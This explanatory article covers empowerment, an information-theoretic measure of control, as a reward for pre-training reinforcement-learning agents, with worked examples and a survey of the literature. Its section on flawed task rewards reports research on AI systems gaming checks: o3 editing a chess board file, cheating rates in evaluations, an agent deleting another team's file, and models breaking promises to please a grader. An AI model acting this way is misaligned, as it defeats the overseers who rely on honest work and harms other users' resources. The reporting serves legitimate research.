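# Pre-training agents to maximise empowerment before any task reward is given

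## What is empowerment, and how would an agent be pre-trained on it?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can determine what happens next. It comes from information theory, and its unit is the bit. An agent has zero empowerment if all its actions lead to the same result, and three bits if it can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable results. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, summarising it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They proposed empowerment as a utility function that would fit any agent in any environment, so that designers would not have to write and adjust a new one for every case.

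In the years that followed, researchers mostly used empowerment to drive agents that had no task, or as a bonus that made an agent explore while it learned one. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, instead use it to pre-train agents before giving them a task. During pre-training, the agents learn to seek out states from which they have a lot of control. They then learn a task, starting from the behaviour they already have, in a second phase called fine-tuning.

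### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns through trial and error. At every time step the program (the agent) is in some state: a position on a board, say, or a set of joint angles in a robot. It takes an action, and the environment passes to a new state, often with some element of chance. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Designers supply a task reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing at the job they have in mind, and learning consists in adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected total

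$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward for reaching a state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

In this scheme, $R$ need not come from a person. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own interaction with the environment, without reference to any task. Empowerment can serve as an intrinsic reward if control can be quantified.

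### Control as a communication channel

Klyubin and his co-authors took the number from communications engineering. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a sender puts a signal $X$ into a channel and a receiver gets a signal $Y$ out of it, possibly garbled. The mutual information between them is the number of bits that knowing $Y$ tells the receiver, on average, about $X$:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

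The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone observes it. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and $k$ equally likely outcomes have an entropy of $\log_2 k$ bits. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known, which is due to noise.

Mutual information depends on the sender's habits as well as on the wire. A sender who transmits the same symbol all day conveys nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity gets rid of this dependence by assuming the best possible use of the channel:

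$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

For empowerment, sender and receiver are one agent at two moments. What it does is the signal that goes in, what its sensors register later is the signal that comes out, and the world in between is the channel. The empowerment of a state $s$ over one step is then

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s),$$

where $A$ is the action and $S'$ the next state as the agent senses it. Over $n$ steps the input becomes a whole sequence of actions:

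$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;S_n\mid s).$$

The number $n$ is the horizon. Conditioning on $s$ makes it possible to compare places. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on measures of this kind, uses the term "context-free empowerment" for the version without this condition, which describes only an agent's general ability to affect what it senses.

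Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing actions, so it does not depend on the policy the agent actually follows. As Belikov (2026) points out in a technical note in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, it depends only on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions. Training can therefore teach an agent to move to states with higher empowerment, but it cannot raise the empowerment of the state the agent is in.

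Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can sense. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as the potential to imprint information on the environment in a way that the sensors can recapture. *Empowerment*, a 2005 companion paper by the same researchers, explains why with an example from neurosurgery. A surgeon may notice that a patient can make one particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any consequence, then from the patient's perspective that control does not exist.

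### A 5 by 5 grid

When each action has a fixed outcome, the noise term $H(S'\mid A)$ is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this result in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years.

For example, an agent on a walled 5×5 board can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. From the centre it can reach five different cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits. From a corner it can reach three, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits.

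| Horizon | Centre | Middle of an edge | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 4 steps | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 19 cells, 4.25 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits |
| 8 steps | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

The corner also shows why the definition needs a maximum. Two of the four moves run into a wall there, so they have the same effect as staying put. An agent that chose among its five actions with equal probability would stay in the corner three times out of five, and its actions would convey only 1.37 bits. The agent reaches the capacity of 1.58 bits by choosing so that each of the three possible outcomes is equally likely. Because of the maximum, having several actions with the same effect neither raises nor lowers empowerment.

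At two steps the gap between centre and corner is about 1.1 bits, enough to guide an agent. At eight steps there is no gap, because an agent can get from any cell to any other and every cell scores $\log_2 25$. Schneider and his colleagues found the same problem in a larger grid, where a horizon of 32 steps produced a mostly uniform map. Their remedy, discounted empowerment, adds up many horizons and gives the longer ones less weight. A very short horizon also fails to distinguish many cells. At one step all nine inner cells of the 5 by 5 board tie at 2.32 bits, since none of them touches a wall.

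Cells near the centre of this board have higher empowerment. The average cell is 2.4 steps from the centre and 4 steps from a corner. Klyubin and colleagues found the same tendency in a 10 by 10 maze, where ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was roughly anti-correlated with a cell's average distance to all the others. They observed that empowerment and average distance can still differ if there is a predator in the maze. Once the predator has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect, so the agent's empowerment is zero, but distances in the maze are unchanged.

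Another of their experiments shows that empowerment measures more than room to move. On an unbounded board with the same five actions, an agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, so five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. Adding a fixed box blocks some movement and lowers the value nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push instead raises the value beside it to 7.79 bits, because the agent can now bring about about 221 different combinations of its own position and the box's. When they left the pushable box out of the agent's sensor, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box. Empowerment therefore depends on what the designer lets the agent sense, as well as on the world.

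### What noise does

Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, each with a matching outcome, but the outcomes swap one time in ten. If the agent uses both actions equally often, the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit, and knowing the action reduces it to 0.47 bits. The action therefore conveys 0.53 bits about the outcome, which is the most that any mix of the two actions can achieve. An agent that went left 90% of the time would convey only 0.21 bits. Without the swaps, the maximum would be 1 bit, so a 10% error rate removes nearly half of the agent's control.

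Now suppose the outcome is a coin toss that the agent cannot affect. The outcome still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the action removes none of it, so the empowerment is $1-1=0$. Randomness alone therefore gives an agent no empowerment, however much it makes the environment vary.

In noisy worlds, counting cells is no longer enough to calculate empowerment. The iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum in small cases, while large ones need learned approximations. Empowerment can still be understood as a kind of count. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, informally describe it as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states. For the unreliable pair of actions, that number is $2^{0.53}$, or about 1.44, which is more than one outcome but well short of two.

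Jung and his co-authors computed empowerment for a standard test problem, a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid whose moves have a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Over three steps, the effective number of outcomes ranged from about 5 to about 16. Central cells scored high and corners low, as on the plain board. The cell where a passenger was waiting also scored higher than it otherwise would, as did the destination once the passenger was in the car, because the taxi can pick up and drop off only in those cells. They are the subgoals of the taxi's usual task, but they stood out only because of these extra options, since the researchers had specified no reward for carrying passengers.

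### Having options and using them

Researchers have used "empowerment" for two different quantities, which has caused much confusion. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there is in control, in the sense that every trail down is open. If the hiker then sets off down one trail, they are exerting control, but they give up some of the alternatives.

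Potential empowerment scores the peak. It is the channel capacity from the agent's behaviour to its future states, starting from a given state, and it is what Klyubin and his co-authors defined in 2005. Effective empowerment scores a set of descents. It is the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours achieves from that state. If $Z$ is a code that selects one behaviour from the set, $\pi$ the policy that receives the code as an input, and $S_+$ a later state, then

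$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)=I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0),\qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0).$$

On the 5 by 5 board, with a horizon of one step, the centre has a potential empowerment of 2.32 bits, whatever the agent does there. This is the most effective empowerment any repertoire of behaviours can have at the centre. A repertoire of two equally likely behaviours, "go up" and "stay", has 1 bit, and a repertoire of five behaviours that all go up has 0 bits.

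An agent can have high potential empowerment and no effective empowerment. One that has learned to maximise potential empowerment over two steps walks to the centre cell, where its potential empowerment is 3.70 bits, and stays there. Since it always stays, its actions convey nothing about where it will be next, and its effective empowerment is zero. This is consistent with the definition of empowerment, which concerns only what an agent *could* do. Salge and colleagues state that the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity differs from the one by which an empowerment-driven agent acts.

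Ji, Levine and their co-authors trace the distinction between on-policy and potential empowerment to Capdepuy's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, and add that modern papers do not always observe it. Belikov uses "on-policy empowerment" for the mutual information under the agent's own choice of actions and shows that it can never exceed the capacity. He then uses "empowerment maximisation" for training that pushes an agent both towards the capacity and towards states where the capacity is high. An agent rewarded for on-policy empowerment has to keep varying its actions, while one rewarded for potential empowerment may settle in one spot. Readers cannot tell which behaviour to expect from the phrase "empowerment-maximising agent" alone.

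Schneider and colleagues make nearly the same distinction with different terms. Their capacity-achieving policy is the distribution over actions that attains the maximum in the definition of empowerment. It spreads the agent over the outcomes available from its current state, without steering it towards a better state. Their capacity-maximising policy takes the agent to states where the capacity is high. The capacity-achieving policy matches effective empowerment only loosely, because effective empowerment is a score that can be computed for any repertoire, good or bad, whereas a capacity-achieving policy is by definition the best available.

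Other papers use different names for the distribution that attains the maximum. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) calls it the source distribution and uses it only to estimate empowerment, while a separate policy receives empowerment as its reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls it the probing policy. Without an adjective, "empowerment" usually means the potential kind, which is the sensible convention.

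### Fixed plans and reactive behaviour

The formula for $n$ steps assumes open-loop control, in which the agent chooses all its actions in advance and observes the result only at the end. A closed-loop policy lets each action depend on what the agent has sensed so far.

Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are equal on the deterministic board, because the agent has nothing to find out along the way. With noise they can differ. For example, a coin toss after the agent starts might decide whether a lamp's two-way switch is wired straight or crossed. The agent can see the wiring before it throws the switch, and its final sensor reading shows only whether the lamp is lit. With a plan fixed in advance, the lamp ends up on half the time whichever way the plan sets the switch, so open-loop empowerment is zero. The reactive policies "look, then turn it on" and "look, then turn it off" work every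 time, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. For the same horizon and sensor, closed-loop empowerment is never smaller than open-loop empowerment, because a fixed plan is a policy that does not depend on what the agent sees.

Most early work used open-loop sequences because the mathematics was simpler. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to add a great deal of computation but make little difference in most scenarios. Practice has since shifted towards closed-loop policies. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions of "behaviour" from earlier work: the next action, a sequence of actions, and the index of a closed-loop policy. It chooses the third, on the grounds that closed-loop policies measure what a standard reinforcement-learning agent can actually do. Each policy is a skill, meaning one behaviour from a learned set.

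The two 2026 papers by Ji and her co-authors also replace the fixed horizon with a random one. At each step there is a probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping, and $S_+$ is the state at that moment. $S_+$ therefore follows the skill's state occupancy, the distribution over the states it visits with later visits discounted. Researchers still have to choose the average horizon by setting $\gamma$. It is about a hundred steps with $\gamma=0.99$ and about ten with $\gamma=0.9$.

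### From a score to a pre-trained policy

The first step is to estimate the empowerment of each state. Schneider and colleagues worked on a grid and could calculate it for every cell before training began, because the value does not depend on a policy. Large environments have too many states to tabulate, so Ji and colleagues, in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate the value from the skills an agent is learning at the same time.

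The estimate then takes the place of the reward. Where a designer would have written a task reward $R(s)$, the agent receives $\mathcal{E}(s)$, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most of it over time:

$$\pi_{\text{pot}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathcal{E}(s_t)\Big].$$

An agent can gain empowerment by moving to parts of the world where empowerment is high or, in principle, by changing its own sensors and actuators. Klyubin and colleagues drew this distinction in 2005 and studied the second method as a model of evolution. In standard reinforcement learning, the sensors and the set of actions are fixed, so the agent has to move.

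Finally, the designers replace the empowerment reward with a task reward and continue training the pre-trained policy. Schneider and his colleagues change only the reward, keeping the same states, actions and dynamics, and their policy needs no extra input to specify which skill to perform. The designers hope that the pre-trained policy is closer to a good policy for the task than a random starting point would be.

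On the 5 by 5 board, with a two-step horizon, the reward is 3.70 in the centre, 3.58 in the four cells next to it and 2.58 in the corners. An agent that starts in a corner will learn to walk four steps to the centre and wait there. With an eight-step horizon, the reward is 4.64 in every cell, so pre-training doesn't favour any policy over another. Suppose the designers used the two-step horizon and now place a goal in the top right-hand corner. Fine-tuning begins with a policy that heads for the centre from any cell, and the agent must learn to go on to the goal instead of waiting there. Each attempt starts wherever the environment puts the agent, which need not be the centre, so pre-training can help only through the policy it has produced. The agent must still walk to the centre first or find a shorter way to the goal.

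## Why train for control before giving a task reward?

Pre-training takes time, and on the 5 by 5 board it can teach an agent to wait in the wrong place. Researchers who propose it anyway have offered several reasons, which fit together into one argument:

1. Task rewards are hard to write correctly, and agents exploit the errors.
2. Task rewards often come too rarely for an agent to learn from them.
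3. Control is useful for most tasks, so an agent can learn to seek it before anyone has chosen the task.
4. Pre-training without labels or rewards worked for language and vision, so an equivalent should exist for acting.

Some people conclude from this that empowerment can replace a task reward. Others draw the weaker conclusion that empowerment can delay the task reward and reduce that reward's role. Pre-training followed by fine-tuning depends only on the weaker conclusion.

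Most of the argument would support any intrinsic reward, including curiosity. Only the premise about control favours empowerment in particular, so the case for empowerment depends mostly on that premise.

### Errors in task rewards

Designers reward what they can measure, which may not be exactly what they want. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) repeats a classic example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it. If the reward depends on how much mess is visible, the robot gets the same reward for hiding the mess as for collecting it.

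Something similar happened when Palisade Research told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. The model hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that this is common. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and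 Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of the scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is evidence both for and against the premise. Agents do exploit errors, but developers can apparently make this rare without giving up task rewards. These tests also show how finished models respond to an instruction, which is only indirect evidence about the rewards used to train them.

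*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% if they believed it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. More training on rewards had made the model much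 more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

This result counts against the hope that pre-training will solve the problem. A language model such as o3 first trains at length on text with no task reward, yet it still learned to follow its grader once the rewards began. Predicting text is different from seeking control, but a reward-free first phase evidently gives no protection by itself. In the scheme of Schneider and colleagues, the agent eventually trains on the same task reward, including any errors its designers made. Empowerment pre-training could help only by shortening the second phase, so that the agent has less time to learn those errors. It could also backfire, since a more competent agent may find an exploit sooner. None of these studies tested an agent pre-trained on empowerment.

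### Rewards that come too rarely

Suppose an agent is rewarded only for opening a door, which takes ten correct moves in a row, each chosen from five actions. An agent that acts at random will succeed about once in ten million attempts. Until its first success, every attempt scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Empowerment can provide a signal at every step. On the 5 by 5 board with a two-step horizon, an agent in the corner gets 2.58 bits, and if it moves one cell along the edge it gets 3.00, so it learns immediately that the move was an improvement. Klyubin and colleagues made a similar argument about animals in 2008. Natural selection gives sparse feedback, an animal can try only a tiny fraction of possible behaviours in its lifetime, and a single wrong action can kill it, so a measure that scores the animal's present state would be valuable even if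 it were only roughly right.

However, designers can also reward the steps along the way. This often works very well, but each extra reward is another thing to get wrong. The first two premises therefore make a better case together than either does alone, because a simple reward may be too sparse to learn from, and adding detail to fix that gives the agent more errors to exploit.

A frequent signal also has to lead the agent towards useful behaviour. If the ten moves to the door pass through a narrow corridor, where the agent has few options, empowerment will reward the agent for staying out of the corridor.

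### Control as preparation

Salge and colleagues begin their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say it is, even with no bottle to open and without imagining how owning one would change their whole future. They would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. According to the survey, these are all preferences for being prepared, and empowerment is an attempt to measure preparedness.

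In their "keep your options open" argument, Klyubin and his co-authors observe that a bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status in its group, and a person with more money in the bank. Each of these measures the agent's options, which are the places the bacterium can live long enough to reach, the mates the chimpanzee can choose from, and the things the person can buy. Othello players already use the number of available moves as a rule of thumb for how good a position is. It should therefore be possible to measure options directly, in the same way for every agent, and use the result as a guide when an agent has no more specific drive.

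This line of thought led Salge and his co-authors to what they call the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment provides a task-independent motivation and produces behaviour "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour." They cautioned that existing work did not yet amount to a conclusive argument, and that such a general statement might be unsuitable for experimental testing until applied to a specific case.

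In the 2014 study *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, an agent with no task lived in a world of blocks and spreading lava. There was no explicit penalty for dying, but the agent avoided it because a dead agent has no empowerment. It also built a bridge and usually kept the lava contained. At each moment it considered only states one step away, scoring them by what it could do in the following 15 steps, yet it still completed the sequence of actions needed to build the bridge.

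Staying alive and being able to move around would help with many later tasks, but completing a task often means giving up options. People value money because they can spend it, and they use a corkscrew to open a bottle, which can't be undone. Salge et al. acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal state with low empowerment. They leave open when maximising empowerment would help with "a later to be specified task", and pre-training depends on the answer.

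Whether control is useful for most tasks also depends on which tasks are likely. The centre of the board is a good place to wait if every cell is equally likely to be the goal, but less good if designers always put goals in corners. Proofs about adaptation have to make such assumptions explicit. If control helps with almost any goal, it also helps with harmful ones, which is why the same fact serves as a warning in theorems about power-seeking.

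Zhou and his colleagues accept that control is useful for most ends but think researchers have been measuring control over the wrong thing. In their example, an agent in a Minecraft world builds a wooden fortress suited to one forest, and the fortress is no use to it once it has to live in a desert. Knowledge of building techniques would have travelled better. They therefore propose *representational* empowerment, which treats the agent's own library of knowledge as the state. If $Z$ is the library, $\omega$ a sequence of edits to it and $Z'$ the library that results, then

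$$\text{RepEmp}(Z)=\max_{p(\omega)} I(Z';\omega\mid Z).$$

A library scores well if the agent can reliably turn it into many different libraries. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) develops the same idea for agents that encounter a series of environments. The fortress is not yet a problem for Schneider and his colleagues, because their agent never leaves the environment it trained in.

### Open-ended agents

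The objections so far have been that task rewards are faulty or scarce. In *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, Ringstrom argues that maximising reward is also not a sufficient objective for open-ended agents, because of the complexity of the control problems they face. These agents keep finding new things to do throughout their lives instead of finishing one job. He suggests that hierarchical empowerment might be particularly good at generating goals for them.

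Silver and colleagues (2021) take the opposing view in their "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, which holds that maximising reward is a sufficient objective for developing general intelligence. Zhou and his co-authors side with Ringstrom, pointing out that an agent trained for one task reward often struggles with a new task, and that reward functions cannot express some orderings of policies.

Ringstrom's objection may be that people cannot write a reward for every goal an agent will have in its lifetime, in which case an intrinsic reward is a sensible answer. Or it may be an objection to reward maximisation itself, in which case it also applies to empowerment pre-training, which maximises a reward too. On either reading, showing that task rewards are insufficient does not show that empowerment is sufficient, and Ringstrom says only that it "might be" powerful.

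### The comparison with language and vision

Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, and vision models from unlabelled images. Both then need relatively little further training to do a particular job. In October 2025 Schneider and his colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning had no comparable paradigm, and they hoped that intrinsic rewards could lead to one. They contrasted their method with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks to pick up new ones quickly. Unlike that approach, empowerment pre-training doesn't require designers to provide a set of tasks.

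The comparison with language-model pre-training is weaker than it looks. Text records how people have done a huge variety of tasks, so a model learns a lot about those tasks by learning to predict it. An agent on a grid can learn only from the consequences of its own moves. Schneider and his colleagues suggest video as a larger source of data, but a video rarely records which actions produced what it shows, and empowerment depends on both the actions and their outcomes. The benefits of pre-training on a grid are also narrower, since the policy is a starting point for other goals on that grid, whereas one language model can be fine-tuned for thousands of unrelated jobs.

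Text pre-training has also proved a good start for acting, at least on computers, because the agents in Gray Swan's tests are language models. Pre-training for action is therefore possible, and the open question is what seeking control would add to text pre-training. Robotics seems the most likely place to find a benefit, since text is a poor guide to physical details such as how hard to grip a cup.

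### Evidence from children and adults

If seeking control is good preparation, one might expect people to do it. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) presents an account by co-author and psychologist Alison Gopnik that links empowerment to learning about causes. On the interventionist view of causation, $X$ causes $Y$ if changing $X$ from outside would change $Y$. High mutual information between actions and outcomes is a sign that the actions cause the outcomes in this sense. An agent that learns an accurate causal model should therefore gain empowerment, and one that seeks empowerment should learn a more accurate model.

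"Empowerment" has a slightly different meaning here than in the 2005 definition. Under that definition, learning how a light switch works improves the learner's ability to use the channel but leaves the channel's capacity unchanged. Yiu and her co-authors concede that existing formalisms do not fully capture the link they propose.

Their most suggestive evidence comes from older work on infants. In the 1970s Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to a baby's foot, and babies as young as three months kicked to make the mobile move. In similar experiments, babies kept acting after they had stopped looking at the result, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when the effect depended on what they did, but not when it happened independently. Nobody had given them a task, and the control itself seemed to be the reward.

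Yiu and her colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines turn a star into another star. The first machine always produced the same size, whichever slot the star went into. The second produced a random size. In the third, the big slot produced a big star, the medium slot a medium one and the small slot a small one. The researchers describe the first machine as controllable, the second as variable and the third as both. The third machine offers $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits of control over size, and the other two offer zero.

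Participants then had to make something new. Asked for an extra small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the correct slot on the machine with 1.58 bits, where guessing between machines would have given 33%. For hats of various sizes, 56% of the children's choices and 87% of the adults' were correct. The researchers also asked which machine people would keep for work, to make new things. The machine with 1.58 bits was the choice of 49% of children and 75% of adults. Only 20% of children chose the random one. (For adults the paper prints 66.7%, which is impossible alongside 75%. Its test statistics fit 6.7%.)

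The second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. One controlled size while brightness varied at random, and the other controlled brightness while size varied at random. To make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine. To make brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the brightness machine. People can evidently tell which parts of an outcome they control when other parts are random.

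But all of the questions above came with a goal, so the answers show that people can pick the right tool for a job, which is different from wanting control for its own sake. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked which machine people would keep *to play with*, which is much closer to pre-training. 59% of adults still chose the controllable and variable machine, but only 31% of children did, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. The children's results therefore support the idea that people recognise and use control more than the idea that they pursue it when they have nothing particular to do.

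Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, gave people more to explore. They had 26 children (average age 9.4) and 24 adults play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes, without a score or any instructions about what to achieve. They scored each player by the achievements they unlocked, such as making tools, and calculated three quantities from the recorded play:

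- Entropy measured how varied the player's states were.
- Information gain measured how novel the transitions were.
- Empowerment measured how reliably the player's actions had led to different results, added up over all states.

Among both children and adults, players with more entropy and more empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain showed no such relationship. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers therefore suggest that variety may be the better guide early in exploration and control later.

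This is limited evidence because of how empowerment was calculated. The calculation gave low empowerment to anything a player had not tried, and then summed over states, so someone who gets further in the game will tend to score higher, whatever motivated them. Many players also had prior experience, as 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had already played Minecraft.

The comparison with artificial agents is even less encouraging. Lidayan and her colleagues trained one kind of agent on an entropy reward, one on a novelty reward and one on a hand-written reward, but none on empowerment. Each kind had 13 runs of a million steps. The hand-written reward gave 1 point the first time the agent reached each achievement in an episode, added 0.1 when it gained health and subtracted 0.1 when it lost health. Agents trained on this reward beat the other two kinds on most scores and did about as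 well as adults on average achievements per episode. They also reached as much entropy and empowerment as the novelty-seeking agents. They did well partly because the reward and the scores both counted achievements. Still, a task reward is hard to beat when people know what they want and can list the steps.

### Replacing the reward or postponing it

Few researchers make the strong claim without qualification. The original 2005 proposal came close, since it proposed one utility function for every agent. By 2008, Klyubin and his co-authors said that more specific tasks are either added to the general drive or eventually emerge from it. Jung and colleagues wrote that "a reward does not need to be specified", but they were referring to problems where the aim is to keep a system "alive", such as stopping a pole from falling over. In those problems, doing the task is nearly the same as preserving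 options.

| Source | Claim | What happens to the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues (2008) | Mostly weak | Specific tasks build on a general drive, or emerge from it |
| Jung and colleagues | Strong, for keeping a system "alive" | Designers can leave it out |
| Salge and colleagues | Weak | Still necessary for goals with low empowerment |
| Ringstrom | Strong, for open-ended agents | Empowerment generates the goals |
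| Zhou and colleagues | Weak | The agent maximises it in each new task, using its library |
| Schneider and colleagues | Weak | Experts write it for fine-tuning |

Neither Yiu and colleagues nor Lidayan and colleagues make either claim. Yiu's group offers empowerment as an explanation of how people learn causes, and Lidayan's group offers it as a guide to designing better intrinsic rewards.

The strong claim fails for any task that requires an agent to give up its options, unless someone adds a reason to do so. The weak claim avoids this problem because the task reward eventually supplies that reason. The weak claim is also easier to test. If it is right, a pre-trained agent should need fewer rewarded attempts to learn a task than an agent that starts from scratch, and the reduction should be large enough to justify the pre-training.

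## How can empowerment be computed?

A task reward usually takes very little computation, such as checking whether the agent has reached a goal. An empowerment reward takes much more, because the program has to solve a separate maximisation problem for every state the agent visits, finding the best possible way of choosing actions there. For most of empowerment's history, this was the main obstacle to using it outside small grids.

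The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Five actions give 25 sequences of two steps, 3,125 of five steps and 9,765,625 of ten steps. In a deterministic world, instead of trying every sequence, the program can list the states the agent can reach after each step and discard the duplicates. On an unbounded board, the ten-step sequences end in only 221 different cells. With noise, however, the program needs the probability of every outcome of every sequence.

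According to *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015), the standard exact method takes roughly $N^K S^2$ operations for $N$ actions, $K$ steps and $S$ states. On the 5 by 5 board with a ten-step horizon, that is about 6 billion operations. If the agent sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels instead of its position, there are $2^{400}$ possible images, a number with 121 digits.

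### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The standard exact method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut invented independently in 1972.

Suppose an agent stands in front of a stiff door. If it waits, the door always stays shut. If it pushes, the door opens half the time. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent pushes, and let $h(p)$ be the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The door opens with probability $x/2$, so the uncertainty about the outcome is $h(x/2)$. Knowing the action leaves 1 bit of uncertainty after a push and none after a wait, or $x$ bits on average. The mutual information is therefore

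$$I(x)=h(x/2)-x.$$

An agent that pushes half the time gets $0.811-0.5=0.311$ bits. *Information Theory* (2009), a set of course solutions, finds the maximum for this channel by setting the derivative to zero, which gives $x=2/5$, so the agent should push 40% of the time. *Problem Set 3*, from another course, shows that the exact capacity is $\log_2 5-2$, or about 0.322 bits.

Calculus is convenient for two actions but not for thousands. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works for any finite number:

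1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall, given those probabilities.
3. Score each action by how much its own outcomes differ from the overall mix:
$$D(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s)}.$$
4. Multiply the probability of each action by $2^{D(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mutual information, which is the average of the scores, stops rising noticeably.

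At the start, the agent pushes half the time and the door opens 25% of the time. Waiting scores $\log_2(1/0.75)=0.415$ bits. Pushing scores $\tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.25)+\tfrac12\log_2(0.5/0.75)=0.208$ bits. Waiting scores higher, so step 4 lowers the probability of pushing to 46.4%.

| Round | Probability of pushing | Score of waiting | Score of pushing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
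| 1 | 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| 3 | 42.6% | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 bits |
| 4 | 41.6% | 0.336 | 0.301 | 0.322 bits |
| Limit | 40.0% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

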